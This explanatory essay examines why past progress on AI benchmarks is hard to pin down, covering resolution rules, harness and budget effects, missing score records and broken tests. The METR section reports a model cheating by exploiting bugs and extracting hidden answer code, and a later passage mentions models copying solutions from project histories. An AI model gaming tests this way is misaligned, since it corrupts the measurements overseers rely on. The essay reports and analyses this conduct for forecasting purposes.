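# Why base rates for AI benchmark progress are hard to establish when the state of the art is unclear

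## What a forecast of a benchmark score needs

AI benchmark forecasting means predicting how well AI systems will score on standard tests by a given date. People do it in prize contests, in surveys and on public forecasting websites, partly because test scores are among the few numerical measures of AI progress. The scores also matter outside research. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect them to be central when regulators decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

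Most forecasters start with past progress. If the best score on a benchmark rose 15 points last year, a reasonable first guess is that it will rise about 15 points next year. That guess requires a current best score, a record of earlier best scores, and some reason to think next year's progress will be similar. For AI benchmarks, all three are less certain than they seem.

### Benchmarks and scores

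A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Eriksson and colleagues describe the usual design as a test dataset that pairs each input with the correct output, and a metric that turns a model's answers into a single number. The state of the art (SOTA) is the best score on a benchmark as of a given date among results that satisfy stated rules, though people disagree about what those rules should be.

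Five benchmarks come up repeatedly in the forecasting record:

- MATH: 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*.
- MMLU: four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.
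- SWE-bench Verified: 500 software problems from real Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, as described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*
- FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.
- ARC-AGI: a series of abstract reasoning puzzles, now in its third version, on which humans have collectively scored 100%, according to Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025).

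A score of 50% means different things on different tests. On MATH, it means the model gave the right final answer to 2,500 of the 5,000 test problems. The answers are numbers or expressions, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score. On MMLU, random guessing scores about 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a model that scores 50% may know only a third of the answers.

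Human scores give a rough sense of scale. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to each of six university students. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Each problem was worth five percentage points, so these scores are imprecise. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.5% for non-specialists recruited online and estimate 89.8% for experts, using some educated guesses where no exam statistics existed.

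### How a question is written, forecast and resolved

A usable forecasting question specifies a number to predict, a date and a way of determining the number. For example, *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The answer will be the highest score shown at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on that date on a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The page also gives a starting score, which forecasters take as the state of the art on the day they make their forecast. It was 38.3%, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 2 February 2026.

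Resolution is the decision, after the closing date, on what the answer to the question was. Much of the work of writing a question goes into making that decision straightforward. Writers who follow the *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, another forecasting site, name an authoritative source, settle in advance how borderline cases count, and provide a fallback in case the source stops publishing. They also apply a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, by asking whether a clairvoyant given the question could say definitively if the event happened.

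The question "What will be the best score on this test on 30 June next year?" is too vague to forecast. Even someone who could see the future would need to know whether a company's own announcement counts and whether the model may use a calculator. Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. That limit favours questions that rely on a single public leaderboard, because a proper search of the literature for a higher score takes longer.

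Even a carefully worded question can still run into problems. For *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize*, a question about a 2025 contest on the second version of ARC-AGI, Good Judgment Open ruled out in advance the score of any model that the organisers disqualified, and it later resolved the question in the band from 20% to just under 30%. But Metaculus had to annul the part on Tier 4 of FrontierMath in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a question on four tests with a deadline of September 2026.

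Forecasters answer with probabilities. One probability is enough for a yes/no question, such as Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* (which resolved No). Good Judgment Open divides the scale into bands for its question on Humanity's Last Exam. In February 2026, its crowd put a 34% probability on a score from 50% to just under 55%, 45% on the next ten points and 21% on the ten after that. On other numerical questions, forecasters draw a probability curve over the possible values. The combined curve of the 124 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) had a median of about 24, with half of the probability between about 22 and 26.7, and 8.7% above 30.

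The width of the curve matters as much as its centre. Under the logarithmic rule in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's score depends on the natural logarithm of the curve's height at the number that came out. Take two invented bell curves, both with their centre at 60, one with a standard deviation of 3 points and the other of 8. If the outcome is 60, the narrow curve scores −2.0 and the wide one −3.0. If the outcome is 71, the narrow curve scores −8.7 and the wide one −3.9. False confidence gains one point on a good day and loses almost five on a bad one. (Metaculus softens the worst penalties by adding a thin uniform layer to every curve.)

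A narrow forecast can still be wrong. In February 2025, ten forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) gave a median of 94.2% for the end of that year, with half of their probability between 90.5% and 96.9%. Epoch AI, in a separate survey on the same benchmark, gives the final figure as 80.9%, about 13 points below the median. That is a large miss for such a narrow forecast, although ten forecasters is a small sample.

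Some questions also require one system to score highly on each of several tests. This adds a second problem, because the best scores on those tests may come from different systems.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class.

Suppose a couple want to know whether their builder will finish a new kitchen on time. Suppose also that 60% of all kitchen jobs in their town last year finished on time, compared with 80% of this builder's jobs and 30% of the jobs in houses as old as theirs. Their kitchen belongs to all three classes, and the figures alone don't show which one to use. The couple could look only at this builder's jobs in old houses, but there may have been only two of those, or none.

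One case belongs to many classes, and the classes give different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Critics have usually raised it against the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that rival theories, including the one that treats probability as a personal degree of belief, face versions of it too. If he is right, a forecaster who adopts a different theory of probability must still choose a class.

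The choice of comparison can greatly change a forecast for a benchmark. Early in 2021, a forecaster could have compared MATH with recent tests of language ability. Hendrycks and colleagues report in the MMLU paper that top models reached or passed human level on two of the best known, GLUE and SuperGLUE, about a year after each was released. Or the forecaster could have looked at how accuracy on MATH itself grew with model size. The best model in the original tests scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, on the existing trend, a model would need around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. The largest model they tested had 175 billion, or about 10^11.

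The two reference classes therefore gave forecasts of about a year and effectively never. The MATH paper left room for faster progress, since its extrapolation covered only model size and it said new methods would probably be necessary. A model had passed 40% by mid-2022.

### The simplest forecast and where it goes wrong

Once a forecaster has picked a reference class, the simplest forecast is a straight line:

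forecast = starting score + rate × time

Imagine a test on which the best score today is either 40% or 50%, depending on which report one believes, and on which scores have been rising by either 1 or 2 points a month. The four possible forecasts for a date 12 months ahead are these:

| Starting score | At 1 point a month | At 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 64% |
| 50% | 62% | 74% |

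The forecasts run from 52% to 74%. Of that 22-point spread, 10 points come from the starting score and 12 from the rate. The balance shifts with the date. Doubt about the starting score costs 10 points whether the question closes next month or in two years, while doubt about the rate costs one more point with every month that passes. On a question that closes in three months, finding the right starting score is worth far more effort than refining the rate. (The line itself is only good for short stretches. From 50%, at 2 points a month, it reaches 100% after 25 months and then keeps going.)

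The table understates the uncertainty by treating the two doubts as separate. Today's score is usually also the last point in the record that the forecaster uses to work out the rate. If the best score a year ago was 28% and today's is 40%, the rate is 1 point a month and the forecast for a year from now is 52%. If today's score is 50% instead, the rate is 22 points in 12 months and the forecast is 72%. A 10-point difference in today's score therefore becomes a 20-point difference in the forecast. In general, an error in the starting score grows by a factor of 1 + *t*/*L*, where *t* is the time to the forecast date and *L* is the length of the record. If the record covers only six months and the forecast date is 12 months ahead, the error triples.

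Starting scores shift in practice. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 55.0% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2.0% to 24% on FrontierMath. The organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after its release, and some forecasters evidently still reasoned from 55%. The final score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, so the year's progress was 25.9 points from the old starting score and 9.2 points from the new one.

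The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, which was too high even though the starting score was outdated and low. Expectations of fast progress more than offset any effect of the low start. Errors in the starting score and the rate of progress can cancel, so a forecast close to the outcome is weak evidence that either input was right.

A forecast can also be wrong because the starting and final scores follow different rules. In the invented test, a forecaster who starts from 50% and expects a gain of 2 points a month will predict 74% after a year. If the best system then scores 74% using software tools that the question forbids, and the best score without them is 66%, the forecast is 8 points too high even though the forecaster judged the pace of progress correctly. Much of that error would disappear if the starting score had also come from a system without tools.

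A forecaster can easily start from a score that follows different rules from the score that will resolve the question. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. If a question resolves from this leaderboard, a forecaster who starts from a company's announcement of a costlier run is using a score that the leaderboard would not show.

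## What counts as the best result

The fastest 100 metres ever timed may not be the world record, because the record only covers races in which the tailwind stayed below a set limit. The state of the art on an AI benchmark also depends on rules about which results count, but no single body sets them.

### A maximum over eligible results

For a date *t* and a set of eligibility rules *E*, the earlier definition becomes:

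SOTA(*t*, *E*) = the highest score among results reported by date *t* that satisfy every rule in *E*

If the rules for which results count stay fixed, the best score can only rise or stay the same over time, unless someone withdraws or corrects a result. Dropping a rule also can't lower the best score, because it makes more results eligible and excludes none. Two people who use different rules can therefore give different figures for the state of the art and both be right.

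The state of the art also depends on a single result, so it falls to the second-best score if the organisers disqualify the top entry. In a 2024 contest on the first version of ARC-AGI, for example, a team called MindsAI reached 55.5% on the hidden tasks, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*. The prize rules required teams to release their code, and MindsAI did not, so the prize went to a team with 53.5%.

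Other common rules cover the tools a model may use, its training data, the number of attempts, the harness (the software around the model during the test), the budget, the part of the test that counts, whether the model must be publicly available, and who ran the test.

### Tools, training data and attempts: MATH in 2023

In a forecasting contest that began in 2021, forecasters predicted the best score on MATH as of 30 June 2023. Models could write out their working and train on anything except the test set. The models did not have to be public, but their scores had to appear in a paper or an official company announcement.

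The question resolved at 69.6%, a figure from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They had a version of GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, then compared ways of choosing among them. The 69.6% came from the simplest method, majority voting, which takes the most common final answer.

The best method in "Let's Verify Step by Step" scored 78.2% on problems from the MATH benchmark. It used a second model to estimate the probability that each step of a solution was correct, then picked the solution with the highest product of those probabilities. But that model's training data included human judgements on solutions to 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, so the contest's organiser disqualified the result.

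Lightman and colleagues trained their model on part of the test set and scored it only on the other 500 problems, which were chosen at random. The 78.2% is sound as research, but training on test problems broke a rule against any use of the test set. Excluding the result lowered the best qualifying score by 8.6 points.

Six weeks after the deadline, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported a third figure in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%. With one answer per problem, the model scored 69.7%, and the resemblance to 69.6% is a coincidence. Asking it to check each answer with more code, and to try again if the check failed, raised the score to 73.5%. Taking a weighted vote over 16 solutions raised it to 84.3%, so almost 11 of the 14.6 points gained came from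 allowing more attempts.

| Score on MATH | Source | Could it run code? | How it chose an answer | Status in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.6% | Lightman and colleagues | No | Majority vote | Counted |
| 78.2% | Lightman and colleagues | No | Second model picked from 1,860 solutions | Disqualified over training data |
| 69.7% | Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Single answer | Too late |
| 84.3% | Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Weighted vote over 16 solutions | Too late, and in dispute |

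The dispute was about whether a model could use a calculator. One reader of the organiser's results pointed out that the Metaculus question text did not rule out a model with a code interpreter. Another, who had helped to collect the human scores for MATH, replied that a comment on the site in early 2022 had ruled out calculators, though the question itself might have left this out. This commenter argued that many competition problems become much easier if a model can try a thousand answers, and that the people who took the test had no calculators either. The commenter did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams behind it allow them.

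The argument could not change the answer for June 2023, but the contest also had questions for June 2024 and June 2025. Anyone forecasting those in the autumn of 2023 had to start from either 69.6% or 84.3%.

Researchers use their own rules to decide which result counts as the state of the art. Zhou and colleagues gave the previous state of the art as 53.9%, a score for GPT-4 without code, although they also cited Lightman and colleagues, who had reported 78.2% in May.

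### Harnesses: ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The third version of ARC-AGI consists of small games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for OpenAI's flagship model of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize published both scores on the day the model launched.

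The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects what to record in its notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses a long conversation when space runs short.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

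| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The worst result with the Provider Adapter is 34 points above the best with the Standard harness. The 99.9% is itself the highest score across six settings. Counting only results at maximum effort would give 98.6%. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch also gave 98.6%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

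OpenAI had already argued against the Standard harness that July. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

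A comparison that mixes harnesses can badly exaggerate progress. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. TNW, which admits it did this too, says the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is a gain of 55 points, which is still very large for successive models from one company.

The choice of harness also affects whether Astra was ahead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16%. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, say they reached 99.95% with the same model, and TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. Astra scores twice as high as Opus 5 under the Standard harness, but if these claims hold up, the two are tied when any harness is allowed.

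### Budgets, subsets and unreleased models

More money usually allows more attempts or longer reasoning. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize reported two leading scores on ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in its contest, which limits computing power, scored 24% at $0.20 per task. The best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, 11 times the cost.

Benchmark organizers do not always apply their budget rules as written. All 12 of the Astra runs in the table above exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 cap, at about $17,300 to $49,800 each, yet ARC Prize still calls the two best scores state of the art. A forecaster who took the cap literally would have excluded both. A $20,000 cap would allow the 99.9% score but exclude all the Standard-harness runs, which cost more.

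The best result also depends on which tasks are scored. ARC-AGI has public tasks, which anyone can practise on, and hidden ones. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report state-of-the-art scores only on hidden tasks, to limit the effect of practice. Scores on the two sets can differ widely without any sign of cheating. When ARC Prize checks an outside entry, it accepts a gap of up to 15 points between public and hidden tasks as good agreement on ARC-AGI-3, but only up to 3 points on ARC-AGI-2.

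Even a random subset adds noise. A score between 70% and 80% on 500 problems estimates the score on all 5,000 with a 95% margin of error of almost four points either way. Both figures from Lightman and colleagues have that margin. Later papers may not mention the subset. *TextualVerifier* (2025), for example, gives the 78.2% as accuracy on "the MATH test set".

Rules on unreleased models affect the date of a record as well as its size. The MATH contest accepted models that the public could not use. ARC Prize sometimes tests a model before its release but may hold back the result until 30 days after it. Until then, the top score on the leaderboard can be lower than the best ARC Prize has measured. A released model can also have unreleased settings. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI changed Sol's published score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5% after Astra's launch, and that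 the higher figure came from a level of reasoning effort that customers cannot buy.

### What counts as a success: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

The rules so far determine which results count. A rule can also change the score itself by defining what the model has to do to pass a task.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

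METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, partly because the test has few very long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 are designed to take 16 hours or more, so scoring a few attempts differently can change the result a lot. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

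The record also depends on which of the three rules is used. An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol falls below it on METR's usual rule and far above it on the other two. Even on the usual rule, Sol's interval runs up to 40 hours, so Sol could be ahead.

A forecaster who used any of the three values as a starting score would be relying on a measurement that METR does not consider robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

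### Developers and outside evaluators

Companies usually publish scores for their own models and for their rivals' models. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which of their models is better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports 88.0% for its own GPT-5.5 and 84.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, while Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and about 81% for GPT-5.5.

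The harness can account for much of the difference, so neither company need have made anything up. Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex CLI harness and 78.2% with Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's developers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 83.1% with Anthropic's harness and 80.4% with Terminus 2. Both models score higher with their own maker's harness, though the margins of error are around two points. OpenAI's 88.0% is still 4.6 points above the leaderboard's figure for GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI, so something else must differ too.

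Outside evaluators also disagree. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) has Claude Opus 5.5 in first place on 1 October 2026, with 87.6% using Terminus 2. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* with 91.4%. The two firms also give different scores for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% and 89.9% respectively. OpenAI had already claimed 91.9% in June for a mode of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs several copies of the model together. The state of the art on this benchmark could therefore be 87.6%, 91.4% or 91.9%.

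A newer version has not settled the matter. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the developers removed 8 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and revised 20, leaving 66, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Artificial Analysis changed its harness from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent at the same time, according to its announcement in The Code/X Archive. Its scores on the two versions therefore come from different task sets and different harnesses.

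In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. One task is worth 1.5 points, so about two tasks separate first place from third. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks but updated programs for checking the answers. A forecasting question about "Terminal-Bench 4" would need to name the version, the harness and the evaluator.

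Another weakness of developers' figures is that companies can edit them after publishing them. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found changes to five scores. The FrontierMath score of a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have a few points of noise, but two Stanford researchers described a practice of rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves.

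Noise alone can produce a record when a company publishes the best of several runs. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five runs will on average be 2.3 points above the model's true average. ARC Prize avoids this by using a single run at each setting, although the highest score across several settings has a similar bias.

Outside evaluation is usually better evidence, since the evaluator has less to gain from a high score and can apply one method to every company. ARC Prize makes this argument for its own verified scores, and says that figures from developers and third parties often differ in their data and prompts. But outside evaluators may still depend on the companies. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI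 could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### Like-for-like scores or the best by any means

People who want strict rules argue that a record is useful only if each score was measured the same way as the last. If the harness changes between two scores, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the model. Opus 5 went from 30.16% to a claimed 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with no change to the model.

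Strict rules also guard against software that works only on the test. Noqta, a technology site, reports that ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness designed around particular public games. The model scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

The main objection to a fixed harness is that it can hide what a model can do. OpenAI's products keep a model's reasoning and condense long conversations, so a test without those features measures the model under conditions few customers will encounter. ARC Prize replies that a truly general AI should manage with its own notes. That is a reasonable standard for general intelligence, but a poor guide to what a company could soon do with the model.

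Some people prefer to count the best score achieved by any means, because someone who wants to use a model for a difficult or dangerous job can choose whatever tools and software work best. If a public model can do the job with a harness that anyone can download, the ability already exists, regardless of the scores on the official leaderboard.

The best score so far is a lower bound on the best score possible. It depends on how many people have tried and how much they spent, so it can jump without a new model or stay low because nobody has made the effort. It is also harder to check. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, takes a middle position. According to Noqta, he would ban harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and allow general settings open to every customer. This rule would allow the features OpenAI wants but exclude software written for particular games.

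Which result to use depends on what the forecast is for. A forecaster needs like-for-like scores to predict how fast models will improve, even if those scores understate what the models can do. The best score by any method is more relevant to predicting when an ability will be available for use or misuse, provided that someone has checked the score and the method works beyond the test. If a question resolves from a leaderboard, only that leaderboard's rules matter.

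When any system will score above 95% on ARC-AGI-3 is a different question from when a model will do so with the Standard harness. ARC Prize's results on the day of Astra's launch were enough to settle the first question, but they also showed Astra more than 32 points short of 95% with the Standard harness.

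## Missing and faulty records of past scores

After deciding which results count, a forecaster has to find them in research papers, company announcements and leaderboards, because no organisation records every new best score on every AI benchmark. Some of the tests behind these scores also contain mistakes.

### How much the largest database missed

For several years the usual source of past scores was Papers with Code, a free website launched in 2018 that collected benchmark results from machine-learning papers in ranked tables. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the site to trace 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language processing, and estimated how many record scores it lacked.

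Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random, ten from each field. The papers introducing these datasets and all the papers citing them totaled 7,595. In a random sample of 365 citing papers, they found 14 (3.84%) with a result that was state of the art when it appeared. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would contain such a result. Papers with Code listed state-of-the-art results from 95 papers, so Ott and colleagues estimated its coverage at 95/291, or about a third.

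Fourteen papers are not many to base an estimate on. The 95% interval for the true share runs from about 2.1% to 6.4%, which means anything from 160 to 490 papers with records. Coverage could therefore be as low as 20% or as high as 60%. (Ott and colleagues chose their sample size to give a margin of error of five percentage points, which is more than the share they were trying to measure.)

Ott and colleagues say they looked for papers with a record that Papers with Code did not already have, so the 14 may leave out records that were on the site. If so, the total is 291 + 95 = 386 papers, and coverage drops to about 25%.

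Even at 60% coverage, the site would have lacked two in five records. Ott and colleagues mention an earlier analysis that concluded the missing papers mostly had few citations. Such gaps matter less for a study of influential research than for a search for the highest score, which may be in a paper that few people cite.

Many benchmarks also had too few results to establish a rate of progress. Only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Two dates are enough to calculate a rate but not to tell whether it is steady. When Ott and colleagues compared the shapes of the curves, they required at least five record scores over at least a year, and only 654 benchmarks (17%) qualified.

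A forecaster could instead look up earlier scores in the comparison tables that most papers include, but these tables are often out of date. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with networks such as molecules. Of the papers he analysed, 67.1% listed at least one older method with a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it. In 38.5% of cases, using the better score closed at least half of the gap between the older method and the state of the art.

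Some of those differences may come from results that followed different rules, which Ritzert acknowledges his software can mix up. But he also cites a clear sign of faulty records. According to several papers, the state of the art on the ENZYMES dataset fell over time, which should not normally happen under fixed rules. The problem was smaller on datasets from the Open Graph Benchmark, which has its own leaderboard where authors can check the best score.

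### The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code joined Facebook's AI division in 2019 with assurances that it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource", according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). Meta, formerly Facebook, shut the site down in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* puts the date at around 24 or 25 July. CodeSOTA runs a competing tracker and so has a commercial interest in the story, but Coursera, an online education company, also gives July 2025.

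Accounts differ on how much disappeared. López-Moreno and colleagues write that some of the information, including historical benchmark tables and links that outside contributors had added, is not fully recoverable. CodeSOTA points to an archive of old papers, datasets and results on GitHub. A forecaster willing to work with raw data files can therefore reconstruct part of the history up to the closure.

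Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that it would continue the project on its own platform. Papers with Code had accepted results from anywhere, but López-Moreno and colleagues point out that Hugging Face requires a model to be publicly available on its site and to work with its evaluation software. That excludes models whose makers sell access but keep the model itself private, and such models hold many of the current records.

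An engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team launched a separate revival of Papers with Code in May 2026. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reports that the site had about 3,000 evaluation results a week after launch. The site accepts blog posts and code repositories as well as papers, so it can include records that companies announce outside the research literature.

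The site's coverage was still small at that point. Three thousand results would be fewer than one for each benchmark that Ott and colleagues tracked, and Ritzert collected nine times as many from graph learning alone. Niels was adding results gradually, starting with models in one of Hugging Face's software libraries. A site that starts with current models can help establish today's best score well before it can show how fast scores rose in the past.

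### How a series breaks off

A benchmark's best recorded score can also stop changing while the database that holds it is still running. Ott and colleagues write that it may stay flat for years because methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling. A forecaster can't tell these causes apart from the scores alone, and has to find out whether anyone has tried to set a new record.

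In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python problems on which forecasters had predicted scores for 2025. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety described a wider shift to Pro among developers in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and switched its own dashboard to the new test. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings.

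A score on Verified and a later score on Pro do not form one series, because the tasks differ. Anyone with an open question about Verified had to rely on results from whichever companies and evaluators kept running it.

Developers can also run a test and keep the result private. If the score is below the record, the record is still correct, but readers don't learn that a new model fell short of it. If the score is a new high, the published record stays too low until someone releases the score or another model publicly matches it.

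Other models are never tested. Cost is one likely reason, since each of ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost at least $17,300. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that many leaderboards are not updated regularly and may omit new models. The study excluded some benchmarks, including the large collection BIG-Bench, because they lacked adequate leaderboard data.

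### Mistakes in the tests

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions.

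That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that wrote a correct fix for every problem could score as low as 83.6%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, only 2.7 points lower. The ten Metaculus forecasters' median prediction was 94.2%, which a model might not have reached by writing correct fixes alone.

A model can still pass a faulty test if it has memorised the original fix. The problems come from public software projects, which many companies use as training data, and OpenAI found evidence that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or their solutions. Because faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, a score of 80% on this benchmark doesn't show how many of the problems a model could solve if they were new to it.

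SWE-bench Pro had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the full set in which 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests could be passed only by using the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen, which the task did not give. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' revision histories, which could have inflated their scores.

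Suppose 30% of a test's tasks are broken, so that correct solutions to them are always marked wrong. A model that can do half of all tasks will score 35%, and one that can do 70% will score 49%, so 20 points of real progress appear as 14. This matters little when forecasting scores on the same test, because the starting score and the outcome share the flaw, at least until scores come close to the 70% ceiling. It matters more when someone uses the 14 points to predict progress on a different test.

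Correcting a benchmark's errors can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50, or 40%, and the only change was the removal of seven problems. Its score would rise to 46.5% (20 of 43) if it had failed all seven, or fall to 30.2% (13 of 43) if it had solved them all.

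Corrected answers can shift the score further, so a forecaster who plots old and new scores on the same trend line can't separate the models' progress from the effect of the revision. Rerunning older models on the corrected problems would solve this, if those models are still available and somebody pays for the runs.

### Sampling error and lucky records

A test without any mistakes still gives an imprecise score, because it has a limited number of tasks. Suppose the tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and the model can do a share *p* of the pool. Each task adds 1 to the total with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*. The standard error, meaning the typical distance between the score and *p*, is the square root of that:

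standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The table gives the standard error in percentage points, with the 95% margin in brackets:

| True success rate | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 (±13.9) | 2.2 (±4.4) |
| 80% | 5.7 (±11.1) | 1.8 (±3.5) |
| 95% | 3.1 (±6.0) | 1.0 (±1.9) |

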